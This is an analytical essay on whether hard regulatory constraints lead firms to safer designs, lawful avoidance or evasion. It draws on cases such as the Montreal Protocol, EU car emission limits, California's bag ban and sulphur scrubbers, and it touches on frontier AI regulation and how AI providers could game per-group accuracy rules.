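# Do Hard Constraints Redirect Innovation Toward Safer Designs or Toward Evasion?

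## Hard constraints and the ways a firm can respond to them

A hard constraint, or bright line, is a rule that forbids something outright or sets a fixed limit, with no payment or balancing test that makes breaking it lawful. Governments have long placed hard constraints on chemicals, medicines and cars, and they now place them on the most advanced artificial intelligence. Supporters often argue that a firm barred from selling a dangerous product will invent a safer one, while critics reply that it will invent a way around the rule.

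Hard constraints have led firms both to safer designs and to evasion. In 1987 high-income countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Few patents or scientific articles had mentioned the likely replacements before then, and Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the numbers rose steeply after the treaty. Twenty years later the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Official ratings fell by 14 percent, but Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, estimated that about 70 percent of the technical progress behind that fall did not appear in on-road driving. The two rules were similar on paper, since each set a number, gave an industry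 years to reach it and carried a threat.

### What sets a hard constraint apart

A tax on pollution lets a firm emit as much as it likes if it pays for every tonne, whereas a ban takes that choice away. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as the cost of doing something permitted and a sanction as the punishment for doing something forbidden. According to a summary of the article by Living Economics, a sanction, unlike a price, makes a person's costs jump suddenly at the edge of the forbidden zone. Some firms treat the fine as a price anyway, multiplying it by the chance of being caught to decide whether breaking the rule is worth it.

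Liability applies after harm has occurred. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, described a liability rule as one that lets a person destroy someone else's legal entitlement if he pays a value set by the state. A factory owner, for example, can keep polluting his neighbours' air as long as he compensates them. Under their rule of inalienability, even a willing buyer and a willing seller may not trade. A product ban is close to inalienability because no price makes the sale lawful. Liability has an uncertain effect on innovation. McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation*, a review for the British government, concluded that the threat of lawsuits may push firms towards safer products or back towards tried and tested ones.

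Another approach is case-by-case judgment, in which an official or a judge weighs a particular product's benefits against its harms. Drug approval works this way, and Stewart (2010) noted in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* that a company may not know whether the US Food and Drug Administration will approve its drug, or whether approval will take two years or ten. A bright-line rule removes most of that doubt, but it also lets anyone who wants to get around it see exactly where the limit is.

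Real laws mix these instruments. A European carmaker whose fleet averaged more than the target of 130 grams per kilometre owed five euros per car for the first excess gram, and the rate rose to 95 euros per gram from the 134th gram on. At the 2007 average of 146 grams, the penalty would have been €1,280 on a car that sold for about €22,250, which looks a lot like a price. But according to Reynaert, every firm had reached the full target by 2014, so the penalty seems to have worked mainly as a threat, with firms designing cars to meet the target as they would have under a flat prohibition. The car limit is therefore useful evidence about hard constraints, though not a pure example of one.

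### Four forms

The simplest hard constraint is a list of named items, which covers only what its drafters thought of. A school that forbids peanuts in packed lunches, for example, still allows cashews. The Montreal Protocol also began as a list, with scheduled cuts for the substances on it. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cuts into a complete ban and lengthened the list.

A *class-based ban* covers everything that shares a structure or an effect, whether or not anyone has named it. For example, California passed a law in 2014 that forbade most grocery and convenience stores to hand out "single-use carryout bags". According to *Single-Use Carryout Bag Ban*, a guide from CalRecycle, the state's recycling department, this meant bags of any material except recycled paper bags and certified reusable bags. A new thin plastic would ordinarily have been banned as soon as someone invented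 it. Class-based bans usually need exceptions, though, and these are again written as a list. California's law exempted prescription bags, bags for loose food and the handleless covers that dry cleaners put over clothes.

The same law shows the other two forms. To count as reusable, a plastic film bag had to be at least 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch) thick. Thickness is a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what matters, here the likelihood that a shopper will reuse the bag. A numerical limit like this creates a *notch*, a point where a small change in the measured quantity brings a large jump in legal burden. Stores could sell a 2.25-mil bag at checkout for ten cents, but a 2.24-mil bag was banned there.

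Reusable bags also had to be designed for at least 125 uses, and an independent laboratory or certification body had to confirm it. This rule sets a required level of measured performance and lets the manufacturer choose how to reach it, whereas a specification standard dictates the material or technique. Stewart argues that this freedom lowers the cost of complying and the risk of a "dud", an invention that meets the rule but fails in the market. A standard is *technology-forcing* when no technology available at the time of the rule reaches the required level, so the regulator is relying on engineers to develop one.

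Stores responded to the bag law by replacing thin bags with thicker ones that met the standard, and customers paid the fee, used the bag once and threw it out, according to the Daily Journal's *What California's plastic bag ban reveals about regulating waste by material type*. The weight of grocery and merchandise bags that Californians discarded rose 47 percent, from 157,385 tons in the year the law passed to 231,072 tons in 2022. These figures come from *Ban on Plastic Bags being Provided at Grocery Store Checkouts Takes Effect*, a press release from Sen. Catherine Blakespear, who wrote the replacement law. They only compare totals before and after the law, and the period includes the pandemic, so they can't show how much waste the law itself added. The 125-use test measured a bag's durability, not whether shoppers reused it, so a bag could pass and be thrown out the same day. Since 1 January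 2026, stores may offer only paper bags at the checkout.

### What firms do next

The hoped-for response is a safer redesign, and the research and design work that produces one is *substitute innovation*: finding something that serves the same purpose as the forbidden thing. It needs somewhere to go. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, argue that rules stimulate invention only where firms have credible routes to alternative technologies, and that otherwise they mostly raise costs. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, as were several public regulators.)

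A ban can also lead to *regrettable substitution*, in which a lawful product replaces the banned one but carries a similar harm or a new one. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, are a partial example. They spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. A firm may make such a substitution in good faith, because nobody has yet tested the replacement as thoroughly as the banned product.

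*Gaming* means satisfying the measure that a rule uses without reducing the risk that the rule was written for. A firm can do this lawfully through *avoidance*, which stays within the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose, as when a store sold thick throwaway bags. It can also do it unlawfully through *evasion*, which breaks the rule and hides the breach, as when a carmaker programs an engine to run clean only when it detects a laboratory test.

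*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects older examples of avoidance. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The paper uses the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey zone between avoidance and evasion. It explains that a firm may end up there because the cost of compliance gives it a reason to escape a rule, while heavy fines give it a reason to follow the rule's literal wording.

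Induced innovation can help firms avoid a rule as well as make products safer. Stewart separates compliance innovation, which brings a product within the rule, from circumventive innovation, which takes the firm outside the rule's scope. His example of the second is a bank that faces new rules on checks and develops electronic transfers instead. He expects narrow rules to lead to circumventive innovation and broad rules to lead to compliance innovation.

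A firm may also leave, either by dropping the product or by making and selling it somewhere else. The Montreal negotiators tried to prevent relocation by restricting trade in the listed substances with countries outside the treaty. A firm may also invent less because staff spend their time on paperwork, investors stay away, or the constraint rules out materials that researchers would have used. Scholars disagree about how often this happens. *Regulation and Innovation Revisited* describes one camp that expects prohibitions to reduce innovation by shrinking the range of usable technology, and another that expects them to send firms looking for alternatives. The same rule can have both effects within one industry. McEntaggart and colleagues note that a limit on quantity may spur innovation by firms that fail to meet it, weaken the incentive for those already below it, and deter newcomers.

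### Why the same act can be hard to classify

Suppose a law caps the amount of a toxic ingredient in each bottle of cleaning fluid, and the manufacturer responds by halving the bottle's size. This makes the product safer for a child who might drink a bottle, because it halves the largest possible dose. It doesn't reduce the amount that goes down the drain, because customers will buy two bottles for the same job. Whether the change is redesign or gaming therefore depends on which risk the legislators had in mind and on what buyers did afterwards, which laboratory tests of the bottle can't show.

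A company's motive doesn't determine whether its response to a rule is evasion or a safer design. A company may shrink its product only to escape the rule and still make the world safer, or it may want a safer product and pick a bad substitute. The mutated seeds are a harder case, since people who disagree about whether genetic modification is dangerous will also disagree about whether the seed producers avoided a real protection or a pointless one. Researchers can, at least in principle, determine whether the harm fell, and whether it fell by as much as the official measure did.

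### The AI terms

The same problem arises with limits on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many applications. A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Legislators who set a threshold in FLOP are using a proxy, as California did with thickness. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. It resembles a performance standard, except that a high score triggers the added requirements. A *prohibited-use list* names purposes for which nobody may build or use an AI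 system, and it can appear in a statute or in a company's terms of service.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a constraint made products safer, a researcher needs evidence that the harm itself, or people's exposure to it, fell in actual use. A fall in the quantity the rule measures is not enough. The researcher also needs to estimate what would have happened without the rule, usually from a comparable product or place the rule did not cover, and to check whether the replacement caused harm of its own.

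The evidence of gaming is that the official measure improves while the harm does not decrease. Establishing evasion also requires proof that the firm broke the rule and concealed it, such as hidden test software, a seized shipment or a laboratory result that contradicts the label. Avoidance is easier to see because it is legal. Products cluster just inside the limit, or sales shift to substitutes that fall outside the rule's definition.

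No single method captures all of these responses. Counts of patents, research spending and new products show whether firms are searching for alternatives, but they don't separate harmful substitutes from harmless ones. Studies of where products fall relative to a legal limit can show that firms are designing products to just meet it, but not whether anyone is worse off as a result. Comparing official tests with real use measures the gap directly, though only where someone can measure real use. Case histories of banned chemicals and withdrawn medicines follow a replacement long enough to find its faults, but they cover few cases, and probably the famous ones. Sales, seizure and laboratory records give some view of illegal markets, which firms and dealers try to hide. Experiments can vary the rule or the auditor while holding the rest constant, usually on a small scale and with less money at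 stake than a car company has.

Evidence on AI is still limited. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU's AI Act because the law was so new, and they drew on precedents involving seeds, whales and cars.

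## What economic theory predicts

The idea that constraints can make firms invent comes from a theory about prices. In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when an input such as labour becomes more expensive, new technology tends to use less of it or replace it. Economists call this *induced innovation*. They later revived the idea as *directed technical change*, which, as Dugoua explains, also covers the size of the market for an invention and the effects of regulation. In the simplest version, a regulation is an extra cost and a ban is the extreme case. Whoever finds a lawful substitute for a banned product can sell to everyone who used to buy it.

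On this view, invention recovers at least part of what the rule costs. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, went further and argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead to inventions that repay the whole cost of complying and sometimes more. This claim is now known as the Porter hypothesis, after the business scholar Michael Porter. One of their examples is Raytheon, an electronics manufacturer that had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with CFCs. Its scientists first thought this impossible, but then found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered operating costs and improved average quality.

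Economists often argue that a profit-seeking firm doesn't need a law to make it do something profitable, because it would already have done it. Porter and van der Linde reply that managers have limited attention and poor information, so they miss many profitable changes. They cite Green Lights, a US government programme that advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms carried them out only after joining. But Green Lights was voluntary, so it is better evidence for advice than for compulsion. Porter and van der Linde also cite a study of 181 waste-reducing changes at 29 chemical plants, of which only one raised net costs. However, the plants presumably turned down changes that looked unprofitable, and managers gave waste-disposal costs as a reason more often than regulation.

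Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, objected that such savings are special cases and tiny next to the cost of controlling pollution. According to *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, against estimated savings of less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde answered that cost estimates leave out innovation. For example, analysts had expected a permit to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide to cost $300 to $600 or more in the first phase of a US trading scheme, but the actual price was $170 to $250. This large error shows that compliance was cheaper than forecast, but not that it paid for itself.

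Hard constraints can lead to safer designs even if the Porter hypothesis is wrong, because a firm will redesign at a loss whenever its other options cost more. Porter and van der Linde expect strict rules to produce more invention than lax ones, because a firm can meet a lax rule by fitting a filter. But they prefer taxes and tradable permits to fixed emission levels, since a firm that has reached a fixed level has no reason to cut emissions further.

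### Redesign, gaming or exit

Suppose, for illustration, that a new rule forbids a firm's product in its present form. Redesigning the product costs 40, and leaving the market loses 60. Gaming the rule costs 10, plus a fine of 100 if the authorities catch the firm, which happens with probability *p*. The expected cost of gaming is therefore 10 + 100*p*, and the firm redesigns when this exceeds 40, that is, when *p* is above 0.30.

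If research cuts the cost of redesign to 25, the value of *p* above which the firm redesigns falls to 0.15. Firms would then switch from gaming to redesign under an agency that catches one offender in five, even if it hired no more inspectors. If redesign costs 80, the firm never chooses it, because leaving is cheaper. It games while *p* is below 0.5 and exits above that.

| Cost of redesign | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 |
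| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | game | redesign | redesign | redesign |
| 40 | game | game | redesign | redesign |
| 80 | game | game | game | exit |

In the bottom row, stricter enforcement removes the product from the market without producing a safer one. Research that cuts the cost of the safer design from 80 to 65 doesn't change this, because exit still costs only 60.

Fines apply only to evasion. A firm that can lawfully avoid the rule at a cost of 10 pays no fine, so avoidance is cheaper than redesign however many inspectors the agency employs. Legislators would have to close the loophole to change this.

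The cost of redesign also varies between industries. Ashford and Heaton (1983), in *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry*, distinguish young industries, whose products still change often, from mature ones with specialised, automated plants where any change is expensive. They expect the mature industries to resist most. The same rule can therefore lead firms to redesign in one industry and to game the rule or exit in another.

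### Why products stop at the line

Many rules apply only above a certain size. Suppose every product larger than 100 carries a burden of 20, such as a licence and an inspection, and shrinking a product by *q* from its ideal size costs its maker 0.2*q*². A maker whose ideal size is 106 can avoid the burden by shrinking the product by 6, at a cost of 7.2. At 110, shrinking to 100 costs 0.2 × 10² = 20, the same as the burden, and above 110 it costs more. Products with an ideal size between 100 and 110 are therefore made at exactly 100, and larger ones don't change. A graph of sizes would show a cluster at 100 and a gap between 100 and 110, the pattern researchers look for in real products.

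If a charge of 2 for each unit above 100 replaces the burden, shrinking by one more unit saves 2 and costs about 0.4*q*, so the maker stops at *q* = 5. Every product with an ideal size above 105 therefore shrinks by 5. If ideal sizes are spread evenly from 100 to 120, the average product shrinks by about 4.4 under the charge and 2.5 under the notch. If they are spread evenly from 100 to 110, the notch produces the larger average reduction, 5 compared with 3.75.

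A ban on anything larger than 100 changes more products than the burden does. If exit costs 60, makers whose ideal size is between 100 and about 117 shrink their products to 100, and products with larger ideal sizes disappear.

In this example, size might be the harm itself or only a proxy for it. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, analysed rules that target one property but set the limit according to another, such as fuel-economy standards that are looser for heavier cars. In their theory, such a rule works like two incentives, one to save fuel and one to add weight. If the limit loosens in steps, carmakers gain by adding just enough weight to reach the next step. A sliding standard evens out the cost of complying, since a flat one would require a much bigger improvement from a large car than from a small one. Ito and Sallee argue that letting firms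 trade credits for exceeding a flat standard would even out the cost more completely, without rewarding weight.

### What the measure leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. In their model, an employee divides attention among tasks that the employer can measure with varying accuracy. Attention takes effort, so a bigger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores likewise warned that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested skills. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. Teaching to the test is a kind of avoidance, but Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case of evasion, in which a South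 Carolina teacher passed answers to her pupils before a state test.

A limit on one measured hazard can lead a design team to spend its time lowering that number and neglect hazards that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also contains an argument for prohibitions, however. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting whatever competes with it, and they find that restrictions make most sense where performance is hard to measure. Their model is about employers, but by the same reasoning, a regulator who can't measure safety reliably might do better to forbid a dangerous activity than to set a safety score, provided the activity is easy to recognise.

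### Precise rules and broad standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before anyone acts. A judge decides what a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. For example, if a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case, and a standard costs 20 to write and 5 per case, the rule is cheaper once there are more than 20 cases.

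Firms are more likely to comply with a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires. But a rule that is clear enough for this often matches the actual danger poorly. For example, a size limit of 100 burdens a harmless product of size 120 and misses a dangerous one of size 90. Legislators can improve the match by adding detail, but each exception creates another limit that firms can design up to.

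Firms find it harder to design products that only just comply with a standard than with a precise rule, because they can't know exactly where a court will draw the line. But a firm knows its costs better than a judge does, so under a standard it can plead that a safer design was too expensive. Whether people look harder for loopholes in precise rules is a question for experiments.

### Mixing forbidden behaviours

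A firm may also be able to comply with a rule by combining designs that the rule forbids individually. Suppose a medical AI system must be right more than 60 percent of the time for each of two groups of patients. Model A scores 90 percent on the first group and 50 percent on the second, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that tosses a coin for each patient to decide which model to use scores 70 percent on both groups and passes without improving either model.

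*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a regulator can prevent this. The regulator sees only a system's results on a sample of cases. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn depending on those results. The regulator wants every provider that breaks the rule to expect to earn no more than its fee, and every compliant provider to expect a profit.

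They proved that licences can achieve both aims if and only if the set of forbidden patterns of results is closed and convex. A set is convex if every mixture of its members is also a member, and closed if it includes its boundary. Statisticians call a closed, convex set of probability distributions a *credal set*.

This is because expected earnings average out. If a provider mixes two forbidden models, A and B, half and half, it expects to earn the average of what A and B would earn under any licence. A licence that pays the mixture more than the fee must therefore pay at least one of A and B more than the fee. If the rule treats the mixture as lawful, the regulator must either let in a forbidden model or keep out the mixture. Conversely, when the forbidden set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any lawful pattern, and the regulator can use that boundary to design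 a licence that is profitable for a provider with that pattern.

Checklists are vulnerable because a provider breaks the rule by failing any one item. The set of failing models is therefore usually not convex, so a mix of failing models can pass. Singh and colleagues suggest forbidding all such mixtures. In the medical example, this means refusing any system whose two scores average 80 percent or less, because an equal mix of a model that scores 100 and 60 on the two groups and one that scores 60 and 100 would score 80 on both. An honest provider with one model that scores 75 on both groups would also be refused. They also suggest replacing the checklist with a weighted average across groups.

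As with the smaller bottles of cleaning fluid, whether the coin toss counts as gaming depends on the rule's purpose. Patients in the worse-served group get the right answer more often than the weaker group would under either model alone. The coin toss is therefore an improvement if legislators cared about average results, but not if they wanted a sound model.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that providers are rational, maximise their expected earnings and don't collude. Its guarantee concerns their decision to enter, so a bad system can still pass by chance on the sample. Singh and colleagues note that if entering costs 15 percent of what the market is worth, a provider gains by submitting bad models whenever the test wrongly passes more than 15 percent of them. Making the test very strict doesn't fully solve this, because good models then fail so often that their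 makers stay away too.

Three experiments accompany the proof. In the first, a provider mixed equal parts of three forbidden distributions over three outcomes, such as 35, 35 and 30 percent, giving each outcome a one-third chance. A regulator that tested against each forbidden distribution separately granted a licence, while one that tested against all their mixtures did not. The second used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background often indicates the type of bird. A model trained to rely less on backgrounds earned the maximum licence of 250, while an ordinary model failed to recover its fee of 15. This test is weaker than it sounds because the regulator had defined the forbidden set using an ordinarily trained model. The third simulated a limit of 0.6 on the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Providers with a gap of 0.5 stayed out despite meeting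 the limit, and participation began at 0.45. All three experiments used simulated markets, with no real firms trying to evade the rules.

### Predictions that data can test

More time before a rule takes effect should lead to more redesign and less exit, because research has time to lower the cost of a substitute. Theories differ on how firms use that time. Ashford and Heaton expect a phased schedule to bring small improvements sooner and major changes less often. Dugoua argues that each modest but binding step makes the next one cheaper, so governments can agree on stricter targets later. Porter and van der Linde would expect firms to meet a modest first step with filters. They want regulators to promise that a standard will stay in place for perhaps five years, whereas Ashford and Heaton warn that too much certainty about the final limit gives firms no reason to do better than it requires.

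Firms may also respond before a rule exists. Chemical companies were looking for substitutes for PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, years before the US government formally regulated them. A study that counts innovation only from the day a law takes effect would miss that work and underestimate the law's influence.

Credible enforcement should push firms to stop gaming a rule and instead redesign their products where a substitute is cheap, or leave the market where it isn't. The same crackdown could therefore lead to new products in one industry and withdrawals in another. It should do little to reduce lawful avoidance. In Dugoua's account, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions also convinced firms that the phase-out was binding.

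Firms should invent most when a substitute looks expensive but possible. If a good replacement already exists, they will switch quickly and patent little, because there is little left to invent. If a replacement is out of reach, they will game the rule or leave the regulated market.

A product's distance from the limit matters most under rules with a notch. Products just above the limit should move down to it, and those already below have no reason to change. Products far above should stay as they are or, under a ban, disappear. If the whole range of products shifts by a similar amount, the cause is more likely something that affects every maker, such as a change in material prices or customer preferences.

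## Studies of patents, research spending and new products

Researchers who want to know whether a hard constraint made firms invent have usually started with records that go back decades. Patent offices publish the date, owner and text of every patent they grant, many companies report their research spending, and drug regulators list the medicines they approve.

Suppose firms filed 5 patents a year on a substitute before a ban and 30 a year afterwards. Some of that rise might have happened without the ban, so a researcher compares what the ban affected (the treated group) with a similar group it didn't affect. If patents on comparable chemicals rose from 5 to 9 a year over the same period, the estimated effect of the ban is 25 − 4 = 21 patents a year. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

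The method assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the ban. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the ban. The estimate is also biased if the ban affects the comparison group. For example, it would be too large if chemists dropped their work on the comparison chemicals to look for substitutes.

### The ozone treaty

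Dugoua applied this method to the Montreal Protocol. Her treated group was 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Her comparison group was 28 hazardous air pollutants that are used in similar industries but have no connection with ozone. She chose them from a US list of industrial chemicals that includes benzene and formaldehyde, picking those whose patent counts before 1987 had followed the trend most similar to that of the CFC substitutes. She then searched about 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule.

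Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, that yearly count rose by about 21 more than the comparison group's, an increase of almost 400 percent. Scientific articles rose by more than 500 percent. The gap became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, two and three years after the signing.

These figures count some patents several times, because 40 percent of the patents name more than one of the molecules. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate that treats the 14 molecules as one and counts each patent once. It uses the *synthetic control method*, comparing the substitutes with a weighted mix of air pollutants chosen to match their record before the treaty as closely as possible. By this method, patents rose by about 135 percent and articles by about 180 percent, which are probably the safer figures.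 Both estimates include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and of the national laws that put the treaty into force, as well as those of the text signed in 1987.

The rise in patents looks similar in size to what a steep price rise would produce. Economists had estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. At those prices, a 135 percent rise in patents would mean 0.14 to 0.27 percent more patents for each 1 percent increase in price. Earlier studies of energy prices found 0.06 to 0.35 percent more energy-saving patents for each 1 percent increase.

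Dugoua's monthly patent counts climb gradually after the treaty was signed in September 1987, which is evidence against the common claim that it succeeded because the industry already had substitutes. Firms that had been hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them within months, before a competitor could. Secrecy would also have been difficult, since a chemical company had to test a new solvent with the electronics manufacturers who would use it. The two most active firms, DuPont and Allied, do seem to have had a head start, because within weeks of the signing they filed some patents that other inventors later cited heavily. But most of their patents came after 1989.

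The commentators were right in one sense, because chemists had known about molecules of this kind since the 1930s. But they lacked a cheap way to make them at scale, evidence on their toxicity, and equipment that could run on them.

Public alarm could also have caused the rise in patents, since scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 and tied it to CFCs in March 1988. Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes used where consumers never see them, such as in industrial chillers. Patents on almost all of these also rose sharply after 1987.

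A US ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays had taken effect a decade earlier, in 1978, but patents on the 14 substitutes stayed flat. Manufacturers could switch to pump sprays or roll-on deodorants at almost no cost, so the result fits the prediction that firms invent little when a good replacement already exists. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the 14 molecules were meant for refrigerators, foams and solvents, so the count would have missed a better spray pump. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, cite research crediting the aerosol ban with new propellants and with pumps that cost less than the systems they replaced.

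Some manufacturers had begun research on the harder substitutes in the late 1970s. They stopped around 1981, when they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation. Research grew rapidly only after the treaty made regulation likely again.

Dugoua attributes much of the treaty's effect to its trade penalties, which included a threat to ban trade in goods made using CFCs. This is plausible, but the patent data can't isolate the effect of the penalties, because nearly all the high-income countries ratified within a few months of each other in 1988 and there was no similar treaty without penalties to compare. The data can't isolate the effect of the later, stricter targets either. The 1987 text required only a 50 percent cut by 1998, and patents were already rising before the amendments. The original target was therefore enough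 to start the research, though the stricter targets may have contributed to the later growth.

### Car exhausts and air bags

In 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 90 percent cuts in new cars' emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975, and of nitrogen oxides by 1976. No existing technology could achieve these cuts, and Lee Iacocca of Ford said the rules could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

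*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) covers 2,098 patents on exhaust control that firms filed between 1970 and 1998. Patenting rose steeply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s. It rose again around the time of a second set of strict amendments in 1990.

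Every carmaker selling in the United States faced the same law, so Lee and colleagues had no unregulated group for comparison. They measured strictness by the estimated cost of emission equipment on each car and tested whether patents rose with it in each period, allowing for the total number of car patents. Patents rose with strictness in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods of the two toughest laws.

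Regulators set weaker interim limits for 1975, and in 1977 Congress postponed the full cuts to 1980 and 1981 and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Between 1978 and 1981, patents fell slightly as compliance costs rose. The patent counts fit two explanations. The delay may have weakened the incentive to invent, or the industry may have already found its solution by the mid-1970s and needed only to perfect it, in which case fewer patents would be a sign of success.

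That solution was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Carmakers had first tried to comply by adjusting their engines, and Honda and Chrysler met the interim limits that way. But even the loosened limit on nitrogen oxides was too strict for engine adjustments, so from about 1980 carmakers had to adopt three-way converters, which treat all three pollutants at once. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the cost of the 90 percent cut at about $746 per car. By the early 2000s, the equipment on new cars could remove more than 95 percent of each pollutant.

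The 2007 paper on *Innovation and Technology Policy* compares this with a crash-protection rule that applied to the same companies in the same decade. In 1970 the US road safety agency ordered carmakers to protect front-seat passengers by July 1973 with automatic equipment, which in practice meant air bags. Lee and colleagues found that air-bag patents rose with the previous year's cost of complying with safety rules. Yet General Motors sold only 10,000 cars with air bags between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped offering them. Air bags did not return until the late 1980s, when buyers had become more willing to pay for safety.

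The difference may be due to who could postpone the deadline. The paper cites the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, who had earlier pointed out that the EPA needed an act of Congress to grant long delays, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own rule. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from lobbying the safety agency.

The same paper also found no significant link between compliance costs and exhaust patents when it averaged over 1968 to 1998. Lee and colleagues explain that including the quiet 1980s in the average hid the effect of the strict years. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the finding on car exhausts depends on how the researchers divide the period.

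Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, used a better measure of how strict the more recent limits on fuel use and carbon dioxide were. They calculated how much the average carmaker had to improve each year before the next deadline, counting only targets it did not already meet. For example, a fleet that averages 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and must reach 130 in five years has to cut its average by 4 grams a year. Two earlier studies found no effect on green patents, but they used the raw level of the standard, which required nothing of the average firm for most of the years they covered.

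By the new measure, stricter standards led to more patents on electric and hydrogen cars between 2000 and 2016, while patents on combustion engines did not fall. The standards therefore added clean research without visibly drawing inventors away from the older technology. Europe's carbon dioxide limit was among these standards, and Reynaert estimates that most of the apparent technical progress it produced did not occur in on-road driving, so clean patents and gaming can evidently increase under the same rule.

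### Sulphur dioxide from power stations

Power stations in London used scrubbers to wash sulphur dioxide out of their smoke as early as 1926. The US government had funded research on the problem since the 1950s, yet in 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power stations.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, traced 2,681 US patents on controlling sulfur dioxide. Inventors filed at most four a year before 1970, when Congress ordered national air-quality standards, and at least 76 a year afterwards. The timing of new laws and one failed bill explained 39 percent of the year-to-year variation in these patents, while government research spending explained 4 percent. The researchers chose which years to count as the likely response to each law, which makes a good fit easier to obtain, but the jump in 1970 is too large for that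 choice to explain.

A 1987 bill to tighten the Clean Air Act failed, but patents peaked in 1988. Experts the researchers interviewed attributed the peak to inventors expecting the bill to pass. The threat of a rule can apparently prompt invention, as the earlier case of PCBs also suggested.

Sulphur regulation is also the clearest example of a limit changing the direction of research. A 1971 standard let power companies comply by burning low-sulphur coal or by cleaning coal before burning it, and patents on coal cleaning grew quickly. In 1979 the EPA required new power stations to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise release. Commercial cleaning removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur, so patents on it fell sharply and engineers turned to scrubbers, including a new dry type that removed 80 to 90 percent.

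But the 1979 standard covered only new or substantially rebuilt stations, which gave companies a reason to keep old ones running. They bought fewer scrubbers than the industry had expected. This avoidance was legal, and it does not show up in the patent record.

Taylor and colleagues also found that the cost of building a standard scrubber halved over about twenty years, and that new models came to remove more than 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide. Each doubling of the electricity generated with scrubbers cut their running costs by 17 percent. Most of the improvement came before 1990, when Congress replaced the uniform approach with tradable permits, the instrument that Porter and van der Linde prefer. Under trading, power companies mainly switched to low-sulphur coal and added a few highly effective scrubbers, and the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared. That was probably a cheap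 way to meet the cap, but it required less invention from engineers.

### New medicines

The best-known study of medicines, by the economist Sam Peltzman (1973), found that a strict rule reduced invention. After the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress amended the drug law in 1962 to require companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are medicines with an active substance that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

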